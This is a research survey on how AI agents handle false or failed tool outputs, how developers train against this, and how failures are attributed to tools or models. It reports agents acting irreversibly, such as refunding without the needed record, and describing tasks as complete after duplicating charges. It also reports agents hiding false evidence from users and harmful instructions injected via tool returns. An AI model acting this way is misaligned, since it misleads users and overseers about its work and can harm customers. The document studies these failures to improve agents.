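Agents often go ahead when they should investigate further or stop. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Action* with tasks in areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate, that the shop's rules allow a refund, and that the amount is correct. It has to look up the charge in question, not a different one for the same amount.

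One experiment removed a decisive record from 43 tasks that each called for a single action. Agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models acted much less often than with the record, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent at some point called the tool that should have supplied the record, but the study doesn't establish that the agent saw the record was missing before it acted.

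Explicitly warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. They acted less often, in 6 to 10 of 43 runs, when the person making the request said the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory. This claim may have drawn their attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked, since simply trusting it would not explain why they acted less often.

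Stopping immediately isn't a good general policy either. In another part of the benchmark, the correct outcome was to take no action, but the agent first had to investigate and establish why. Across ten combinations of model and agent program, agents stopped too early in 21.7% to 62.9% of these runs. On tasks that did call for an action, at least 93.2% of attempts succeeded once the agent had the evidence, for nine of the ten combinations. An agent should therefore treat a missing record as a reason to keep looking, and stop if the record remains unavailable after a reasonable search.

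### What to tell the user

An agent can reach the right answer without reporting that a tool gave it bad evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with three models by replacing one important tool return in successful HotpotQA runs and letting the agent continue with working tools, 3,175 times in all. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended with the right answer, but 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually failed to notice fluent falsehoods.

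This recovery rate is much higher than in Zhang and colleagues' tests with persistent falsehoods, but the agents here had already succeeded once, and every later tool call was sound. The agents' silence about the false values matters less to someone who receives a correct answer than to the developer, who may not learn of the faulty tool until another agent fails to recover.

Agents also report success after causing harm. In Li's tests, they described the task as complete in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an action, so users who read these reports have no reason to look for a duplicate, such as a second charge.

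Sethi and colleagues looked for fabrications, false refusals and hedged replies, in which the model passes on an unusable value with a warning. Only one of the 5,111 replies was hedged, so users can't rely on a model to warn them about a bad value. None of the nine agent frameworks they checked included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed, so developers need to add them.

A useful disclosure covers what failed, what remains uncertain and what the agent has or hasn't done. If a refund request times out, the agent could write: "The payment service timed out, so I can't tell whether your $120 refund went through. I haven't sent it again because that could refund you twice, and I've asked the billing team to check."

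The agent should mention a fault in its answer if the fault could change how far the user relies on the answer or what the user does next. A timeout that cleared on the first retry of a harmless lookup belongs in the developer's log instead. But the agent should tell the user if it answered from memory after a search failed, if a total covers only some of the rows, or if a conflict between sources remains unresolved. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, recommends carrying such limits through to the final output. For instance, if a database covers only one species, an answer that omits this can mislead even if every value is correct.

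## Instructions, labels and training that change how agents trust tools

Before deploying an agent, a developer can change how it treats tool outputs by adding an instruction to the prompt, labeling the outputs or training the model further. Evaluating these methods requires measuring both how often the agent accepts false outputs and how accurate it is when the outputs are correct.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

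Yang and colleagues planted errors in three tools to measure whether models adopted them, and tried three instructions on six of the models. The compare instruction told the model to check the tool's return against its prior knowledge and the task's constraints, and to base its answer on that comparison. The verify instruction told it to make one substantially different check if the return conflicted with that knowledge or those constraints. The disclose instruction told it to give the user any competing claims and the basis for each.

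The table shows accuracy with correct returns, then adoption of plausible false ones.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

With code, comparing and verifying each reduced adoptions by nearly a quarter with no downside. The effect varied a lot between models. Verifying cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged at about 20%.

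In search, the instruction to compare reduced accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. No other model lost more than 0.7 points. With the instruction, Qwen encountered the planted value on only 204 of 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% without it, probably because it had started answering from memory instead of searching.

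The drops in search adoption are smaller than they look, because the instructions changed which questions led a model to the planted value. On questions where the models saw the planted value both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points for comparing and 4.0 for verifying. Even if models answered correctly every time they avoided a false value, comparing would be worthwhile only if more than 3.3/(3.3 + 5.3), or 38%, of returns were false. Verifying is the better default because it did not measurably reduce accuracy.

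Verifying might also work better in ordinary use than it did here, because follow-up searches returned the same false value and further Python runs had the same error. An agent could get the right answer only from its own knowledge or calculation.

### Optional and required checks

Even when instructed to verify, a model must still notice a conflict itself. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared optional checks with a required one on 31 mathematics problems, with at most one tool result altered per run. The table shows accuracy in runs with an altered result.

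| Check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Required second look before the final answer | 100% | 100% |

The models usually skipped the optional checks. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 runs with an altered result and the calculation check in 19 of 55. When they did use a check, their answers were right in 25 of 26 runs. With the required check, each model wrongly flagged a correct result in one of 31 runs, and neither lost accuracy.

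The perfect scores depend on the fault being brief. Every call after the altered result returned the true value, so in 11 of the 55 runs with a required check, the model recovered just by repeating the call. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool.

### Reliability labels on search results

A search provider could label its results by reliability. When a set of search results contained a false value, Yang and colleagues attached the same label to every result in the set and told the models to consider the label.

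| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |

All six models adopted the false value less often when the stated reliability was "low". When reliability was given as a number, models adopted the false value almost as often at 0.10 as at 0.95, and the difference could be due to chance.

Naming a source had a similarly small effect: adoption ranged from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. The instruction to consider the source may have mattered more than which source was named. None of the labels had a clear effect without an instruction to use them.

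This experiment gives only one of the two numbers because the researchers didn't label correct returns. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) suggests that a wrong label can do harm. It swapped the trust labels on evidence without changing the text. When the swap lowered trust, a four-billion-parameter model's confidence fell by 7.3 points and it requested more searches, as it should. But some verdicts changed too. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", but some were between "supported" and "refuted", although lowering trust in every source at once is no reason to reverse a verdict.

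### Training on examples, preferences and rewards

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models to handle search results, using four methods:

- Imitation of good runs used 194 successful runs with correct returns.
- Imitation with recovery added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a false return.
- Preference training used 327 pairs of responses to the same false return, and taught the model to favour the response that resisted it.
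- Reward training had the model answer each of 452 questions several times, with both correct and false returns, and reinforced right answers.

The table shows the change in accuracy with correct returns, then the change in adoption, both in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
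| Preferences | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Rewards | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, though two of the three drops were small enough to be due to chance. Reward training preserved accuracy but reduced adoption only in Qwen.

The training data may explain some of this. The runs used for imitation training came from Qwen, which could be why copying them harmed the other two models more. Reward training works by comparing attempts at the same question, so it has no better attempt to reinforce if a false tool output leads every attempt to a wrong answer.

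A larger training set also produced only small gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, trained a small model on 1,170 examples that mixed useful evidence with misleading text. The share of responses that repeated forbidden content fell from 72.6% to 68.9%, and the share of correct answers rose from 84.9% to 86.8%. The drop in forbidden content was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

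### How the training mix sets the level of trust

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory and can't tell false tool results from correct ones by reading them. When its memory and the tool result disagree, training will reinforce relying on whichever is right more often. If a share f of results is false, and these errors are independent of the model's own, the tool result alone is right on (1 − f) × 0.4 of questions and memory alone is right on f × 0.6.

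| False returns in training | Chance that the return is right, when only one of the two is | Habit that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Always follow the return |
| 10% | 86% | Follow the return |
| 50% | 40% | Prefer memory |
| 100% | 0% | Always ignore the return |

When 40% of a tool's returns are false, the tool is right as often as the model, and above that rate the model does better to trust its own answer. A model trained only on false returns never benefits from believing one, so it learns to ignore all returns, including the correct ones it gets in use. Calibration training has a similar weakness, because the confidence a model learns depends on the tools used in training.

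The mix matters less if the model can learn to recognize false returns by features such as an old date or a number with an impossible sign, because it can then doubt some returns and trust others. But if the planted faults share a feature that real faults lack, such as a writing style, the model may learn to detect that feature instead.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B with 10%, 25% or 80% false returns. They used distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's word probabilities.

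| False returns in training | Accuracy with correct returns | Adoption rate | Questions on which the model saw the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 of 418 |
| 10% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 of 418 |
| 25% | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 of 418 |
| 80% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 of 418 |

The trained models saw far fewer false values but were no better at rejecting the ones they did see. They had probably become less willing to search, which would make them miss good evidence as well as bad. The mix of returns in the training data may not be the only cause, since the amount of data also differed and the researchers didn't train a version on correct returns alone.

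### Adding noise gradually

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two Qwen models on simulated customer service and delivery tasks with a method called NoisyAgent. Tools could fail, cut their output short, return misleading information or add irrelevant detail, and users could be vague or inconsistent. The method works as follows:

1. Start with clean runs only.
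2. Add noise to some runs of each task, and compare success rates with and without it.
3. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, make the noise more severe and apply it to more runs, up to half of them.
4. Score each run against others of the same kind, so that harder conditions don't count against a noisy run.

The table shows success rates averaged over six task areas, compared with the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise.

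| Model and training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 32.1% | 37.7% |

NoisyAgent improved results on noisy tasks without a loss on clean ones. When the researchers instead added noise to every run during training, the smaller model's success on delivery tasks dropped from 21.5% to 13.25% when tested with noise and from 22.25% to 14.75% without it. These scores were only slightly better than those of the untrained model (11.75% and 13.75%). The researchers favour unstable training as the explanation, but the drop could also have happened because the model learned to distrust all tool outputs.

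Too many failures can also leave a model with few successes to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training, and each failure returned an error message. A small model tolerated a failure rate of 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less reliably.

The NoisyAgent tests used much the same kinds of noise as the training, so the results don't show whether the gain extends to unfamiliar faults. They also measure task success, not how often the agent accepts what a tool returns. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the final action. Much of the gain may therefore come from completing tasks rather than from judging tool outputs better.

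### Faults missing from the training data

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested a model on a type of fault that was absent from its training. They trained the three-billion-parameter model on requests with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no failed calls. In the test, the first call returned an error such as a timeout.

These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points after ordinary clean training and by 23.1 points after the altered training, a drop about 27% smaller. The drop was 23.7 points before either kind of training, so the altered examples mostly prevented a weakness that clean training had introduced. Still, with errors present, the model trained on altered examples was about 4 points more accurate than the untrained model.

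The researchers attribute the improvement to persistence. The share of failures in which the model made no second call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. Persistence helps when an error clears after one call, as it did here, but it does not expose a false value that arrives without an error.

Training entirely on altered examples didn't reduce accuracy on clean tasks, whereas adding noise to every run in NoisyAgent did. The alterations changed requests and tool descriptions but not what the tools returned, so they didn't train the model to distrust tool outputs.

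Other training methods also focus on visible errors. Kraishan reports that PALADIN, which trains agents on runs with added execution errors, raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that PALADIN didn't control whether the tasks remained solvable, which matters because an agent also has to learn when to stop trying.

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) took its failures from 177,700 logged tool returns, of which 24,510 were errors. It sorted the errors into eight families and balanced them so that the model would see enough of the rare ones. Error logs are a realistic source of visible faults, but they don't capture silent ones, where a tool returns a wrong result without an error message.

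### Training an agent to search past repeated claims

Training produced a larger gain when it taught agents to find better evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained small models to answer questions from a Wikipedia collection in which the search results contained many copies of a claim. Some copies were true and others false, but their text differed only in the answer. The model could not tell which claim to believe from the wording or the number of copies, so it had to find the original page. In other versions, the researchers changed the answer on that page or removed the evidence, in which case the model should decline to answer.

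The table shows how often eight false copies overturned an answer that Qwen2.5-7B had got right without them.

| Remedy | Answers overturned |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| Defensive prompt | 61.0% |
| Reward for right answers on ordinary data | 67.7% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% |

EchoSpec trained the model first on demonstrations of how to search past the false copies, then with rewards. With rewards alone, the copies still overturned 69.4% of right answers. The reward was 1 for a right answer with the supporting page, 0 for declining an answerable question and −0.1 for a wrong answer. Once a model has found the page, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining if its chance of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

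On seven ordinary question sets, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 41.1% to 47.1%. But when there were eight false copies, the trained model still found the original page only 25.8% of the time. It also declined to answer 27.8% of the time when the evidence was available.

These gains are much larger than those Yang and colleagues got from training agents to handle false search results. EchoSpec used thousands of demonstrations, and the original page was always available unless the researchers had removed the evidence. In Yang and colleagues' main test, further searches kept returning the planted value, so an agent could resist it only by trusting its own knowledge.

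### Signals inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of false outputs in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fitted weight and add the results to get a score. They recorded activations in three models just after the first Python output, using only runs in which the model accepted the value. The probes separated correct from false outputs almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000 (0.5 is chance).

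The researchers fitted the probe to labelled examples, and it may respond to something simpler than falsehood, such as a number that doesn't fit the calculation. The model's later steps may also make little use of the pattern the probe detects. The result therefore doesn't show that the models identified the output as false and then disregarded it.

In a simplified model, let h be the list of activations, w the probe's weights and u the weights that determine how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. The probe's score is w · h, and the preference is u · h. Moving the activations by αw changes the preference by α(u · w). If u and w are perpendicular, the change is zero, so a signal that the probe reads perfectly has no effect on the answer.

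The researchers then tried to change the answers by steering. They calculated the average difference between activations after false and correct outputs, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations while the model wrote. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B on 100 new problems.

| Steering strength | False values adopted | Accuracy with false outputs | Accuracy with correct outputs |
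|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Mild steering made the model adopt fewer false values without lowering its accuracy when tool outputs were correct. Accuracy with false outputs rose by 6 points, but this could be chance. With full-strength steering, Qwen adopted almost no false values but could hardly answer anything.

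The other models benefited less. At a strength of 0.25, Gemma-4-31B's adoption fell only from 28% to 25%, while its accuracy with false outputs dropped from 17% to 7%. Steering it the opposite way, at a strength of −0.5, raised that accuracy to 36%. The direction therefore isn't a simple control for distrust, and a developer would have to tune the strength for each model while checking its accuracy with correct outputs.

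## Deciding whether the tool or the model caused a failure

When an agent gives a wrong answer after a tool call, a developer has to decide whether to repair the tool, change how the agent uses it or look elsewhere. Failure attribution means identifying which step or component caused a failed run. Developers often can't do this from the log alone, because one run can contain both a false tool output and a careless response to it. Changing one thing and running the agent again gives better evidence.

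### Three meanings of cause

Suppose a user asks an agent to order paint for a wall 6 metres long and 3 metres high. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent searches for the wrong shade of blue, notices the mistake and searches again.
2. A tool that measures walls from photographs returns an area of 81 square metres. The true area is 18.
3. The agent orders enough paint for 81 square metres.

People who ask what caused this failure may want to know where the first error occurred, which change would have saved the run, or who could reasonably have prevented the failure. The first error, the agent's search for the wrong shade, did no harm. The run would have succeeded if the measurement at step 2 had been correct or if the agent had multiplied the dimensions at step 3. The agent could reasonably have prevented the failure, because the user's request contained both dimensions.

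If the request had contained only the photograph, a correct measurement would still have prevented the failure. But the agent would have had much less reason to doubt the figure, and the tool's maintainer would have been better placed to prevent the failure. Responsibility depends on what information each party had and how much effort a check would have taken, as well as on what would have changed the outcome.

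### Three reruns of a failed run

A developer who suspects a false return can test it with three reruns:

1. Give the agent the same false return again and change nothing else. This measures how often the agent succeeds by chance.
2. Replace the false return with the true one.
3. Keep the false return and add a hint to check it.

Suppose a developer does this for 100 failed runs. Ten succeed on the unchanged rerun, 50 with the hint and 70 with the true return. Suppose also that the sets are nested, so that every run that succeeds unchanged also succeeds with the hint, and every run that succeeds with the hint also succeeds with the true return. The 100 failures then divide as follows:

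| Failures | Calculation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Chance |
| 40 | 50 − 10 | Better handling of the false return could save the run |
| 20 | 70 − 50 | The run needed a better tool |
| 30 | 100 − 70 | Something else went wrong |

A better tool would also have saved the 40 runs that better handling could have saved. The developer could therefore attribute to the tool all 60 failures that a better tool would have prevented, or only the 20 that better handling could not have prevented.

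The sets may not be nested. A hint might lead the agent to check everything more carefully and catch a second false return, so a run could succeed with the hint but fail with only the one value corrected. With the same three totals, the number of runs that succeed only with the true return could be anywhere from 10 to 50. The developer should therefore record the results for each failure, not just the totals.

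With only one rerun per run, it is also hard to tell whether a success was due to chance. If 10 of 100 reruns succeed, those ten runs might always succeed on a second attempt, or all 100 might have a 10% chance of success. Rerunning each one several times would distinguish these cases.

Like the hints in ToolBench-X, this hint comes from someone who already knows about the fault, so it gives an optimistic estimate of what the agent could do alone. It may also help just by making the agent try harder. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a method called REFLECT, which controls for this effect by also inserting a placebo message and a repair message at the wrong step. A developer can do the same, and can also add the hint after accurate tool outputs to see how many otherwise successful runs it causes to fail.

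The false value should reach the agent as a tool return again, not as a user's remark, because the apparent source can change how a model treats it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared in their own reasoning.

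The rerun also has to start from a point before any damage occurs. If the agent has already refunded the wrong card, correcting the card number in its history doesn't undo the refund.

ChainSWE, another test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, used this kind of comparison to separate the effects of the environment from those of the agent. Coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the project to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier work. The researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited state.

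### What the log has to contain

According to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, each step of a log should contain the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it carried out and the resulting observation. That is enough to read a run but not to repeat it. A rerun also needs:

- the full prompt, including the date, with the model version and its settings
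- the raw return, before other software shortens or reformats it
- the source, version and time of the return, so that someone can establish the true value later
- the state of files and databases before the call
- the state of any random number generator that affects the tools
- a separate mark for calls that failed because of the infrastructure, such as a dropped connection

People who save an environment's state to replay a run can easily forget to include the random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference came from the environment. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states had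 left out the generator's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

A developer who compared the copies only with each other, or looked only at the final grade, which was the same in every case, would have missed the problem. The study didn't test whether such differences would change a model's behaviour.

Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model, because the same prompt can produce different text each time. The developer then has to repeat the run both with and without the change and compare the success rates.

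### Why the tool is not the default suspect

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, the paper that introduced CASE, had people read 240 tool-assisted runs that ended in a wrong answer, 80 from each of three models. The readers sorted the failures as follows:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model absorbed contradictory evidence anyway | 34.6% |
| The model turned irrelevant evidence into support | 24.6% |
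| The model took partial evidence at face value | 15.4% |
| The model misread correct evidence | 15.0% |
| Unclear | 10.4% |

A more accurate tool would not have helped when the models misread correct evidence. When the evidence was irrelevant, a better search might have found something useful, but the model also erred by treating unrelated text as support. When the evidence was contradictory, the model had a visible reason to check before answering. These three groups make up 74% of the failures, so a developer who blamed the tool for every wrong answer after a tool call would often repair the wrong component.

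The readers judged finished runs without rerunning them with different evidence, and their categories don't show how many of the tool outputs were false. We therefore can't tell from the audit how many failures a better tool would have prevented, but it gives no reason to blame the model by default. In the planted-error tests by Yang and colleagues, models that often accepted false search results rarely went wrong when the results were true.

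Counting failures by source can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a set of safety tests in which harmful instructions reach an agent through different channels. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the task pairs whose channel the researchers could label. After adjusting for the kind of attack and behaviour, the researchers found no clear difference between services and local files. A developer likewise needs to know how often the agent uses each tool before concluding that one tool causes most of the failures.

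### Automatic attribution

Reading logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems. The work took about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. If an agent had browsed the web, the experts had to visit the pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

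The resulting benchmark, Who&When, asks for the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Let τ be the failed run and τ′ the run after someone corrects one agent's action and lets the later steps adjust. Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The action is a decisive error if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest one gets the label. In the paint run, the search for the wrong shade isn't a decisive error, because correcting it would not have changed the order.

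This definition covers only which change to an agent's actions would have saved the run. The false area of 81 square metres is not an agent's action, so the decisive error is the order at step 3, even if the agent had no reason to doubt the tool. *CoLFA* (2026), a later attribution method, includes each tool output in the step of the agent that made the call. A system could therefore identify the right step every time without showing whether the tool or the model was at fault.

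The Who&When researchers tried three ways of having a language model find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where it occurred was right 14.2% of the time. These figures come from 2025 and older models.

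Other projects classify errors, check rules or intervene in the run. The table summarises five of them, as described in Pakhomov and Nijkamp; Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026); *Defa*; and *DCFA* (2026).

| Project | Approach | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Sorts failures into 14 kinds, derived from 150 runs | Failures of verification are also frequent in successful runs |
| TRAIL | Provides human labels for all the errors in a run | Doesn't single out the error that decided the outcome |
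| AgentRx | Checks the run against constraints and passes confirmed violations to a language model | A violation may not have affected the outcome |
| AgenTracer | Plants faults and replays runs to make training data | Regenerating a whole run can change the part before the fault |
| DoVer | Edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes the run | Doesn't report how closely the restored run matches the original |

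DoVer is most similar to the three reruns because it tests a suspected cause by changing it. The other methods can narrow down where to intervene.

### How accurate attribution was in late 2026

Deng and colleagues reran the older methods with 2026 models and compared them with their own method, DeFA. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what it affected, and asks a language model to choose the decisive error.

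In one run, a model misread a correct tool output. An agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, although the table included it. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matches the human label.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact step when using the model GLM-5.2. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, while those in Who&When Pro came from errors that researchers planted.

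| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Counting predictions within three steps of the correct one as correct raised DeFA's score on Who&When to 71.7% and the all-at-once score to 68.5%. This is a lenient test, because the allowance can cover seven steps and many of the runs have only about nine.

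The difference between planted and natural failures was even larger for RecordRoute, a method that Duan, Li and colleagues (*RecordRoute*, 2026) trained on labelled failures. It compares the words and word fragments in the records of a run and selects the record most likely to contain the decisive error. It chose the exact step in 90.86% of the planted failures in Who&When Pro but only 27.06% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, another benchmark. That was still the highest score among the methods they trained on TraceElephant, where the next best scored 18.81%.

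Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this gap. Runs in Who&When Pro average about six records, compared with 27 steps in TraceElephant, so the error could be in fewer places. RecordRoute also had thousands of failures to learn from in Who&When Pro, but only about 200 in TraceElephant. Planted errors may also leave regular patterns in the wording, which natural errors don't. A developer shouldn't expect a score on planted errors to carry over to failures in real use.

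Natural failures are also hard to trace because later steps often look worse than the original error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reached an irrelevant page through a wrong click and then spent many steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts are easier to notice than the click.

The method, SOAP, corrects for this by adding part of the later steps' suspicion scores to the scores of the earlier steps they depend on. Suppose a wrong click has a score of 2 and the last failed recovery attempt has a score of 3. If the later steps that depend on the click average 3 and SOAP adds half of that, the click's score rises to 3.5. Nothing depends on the last attempt, so its score stays at 3, and SOAP selects the click. With a nine-billion-parameter model, SOAP identified the exact step in 47.6% of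 the shorter runs in Who&When and 34.5% of the longer ones.

To choose a repair, a developer needs to know the kind of error as well as the step where it occurred. DeFA found the step in 80.3% of the planted failures but named the right kind of error in only 41.0%. RecordRoute correctly identified the agent, step and kind of error together in 77.47% of cases, but it had learned from labels for the same kinds of error.

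*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, a system that sorts the causes of failures into 16 types and connects each diagnosis to a repair. For example, it adds protection such as retries when a service is unavailable, and makes the instructions more specific when the prompt is poor. It repaired 71.3% of the failures in the test. A successful repair is stronger evidence of the cause than a label, but a developer should still compare it with an unchanged rerun, since retries can hide a fault without revealing its cause.

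### When experts name different causes

The accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested this assumption with MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

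Some of these differences came from different ideas of a good plan. One expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code and mark the first line of code as the mistake. Another might accept that plan and mark a later error. Rerunning the agent could show which corrections would have made the run succeed, but not which plan a reasonable agent should have followed.

When In and colleagues queried language models several times, the models produced explanations that matched different experts. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one label. That probably explains some of the low scores, though a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match an expert. For debugging, they rank steps by the share of experts who marked them as wrong, so a developer can start with the steps that all three experts marked.

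### What models encode but do not report

Zheng, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) that small models hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. They fitted linear probes, like those Yang and colleagues used to detect false outputs, to the activations of seven models reading failed runs from Who&When.

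With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step in 14.3% of the shorter runs and 7.1% of the longer ones. A probe of its activations identified the right step in 47.6% and 28.6%, respectively.

The researchers then tried to get the model to use this information in its answers. They identified attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use) that tended to focus on the failing step. During each new run, they took the step most of these heads favoured and strengthened it in other heads that influence the answer. This raised the same model's accuracy to 30.2% on the shorter runs and 10.7% on the longer ones.

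The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them, but not the prompted models, on labelled failures. A probe may learn what a typical mistake in this benchmark looks like, which would not show that the model has understood the cause. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the tested models' activations separated root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent until the researchers trained an additional system to transform those activations.

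In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, stronger models without a probe did better than small models with one. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs and 35.7% of the longer ones, more than any small model's probe. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the longer runs, at 39.3%. The percentages imply that there were only 28 longer runs, so these differences are small.

### Infrastructure faults in coding benchmarks

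Some failures come from the computers that run the test. Segato (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The same model and agent program ran the benchmark under six settings for computing resources. With the recommended resources as a strict limit, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs. Without a limit, they affected 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

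An infrastructure error in the log isn't always the reason a run failed. Tripling the resource limits cut the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising memory further let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory before they started on the problem. More memory would have prevented these crashes, but so would writing the calculation with the tools already installed.

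The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Giving agents five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Segato advises being sceptical of differences under 3 points between agents unless their resource settings are known to match.

Faults in the tasks can change scores even more. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in a revised version released in May 2026. Nine had broken because external software or websites had changed since the benchmark was created, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution. After the repairs, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%.

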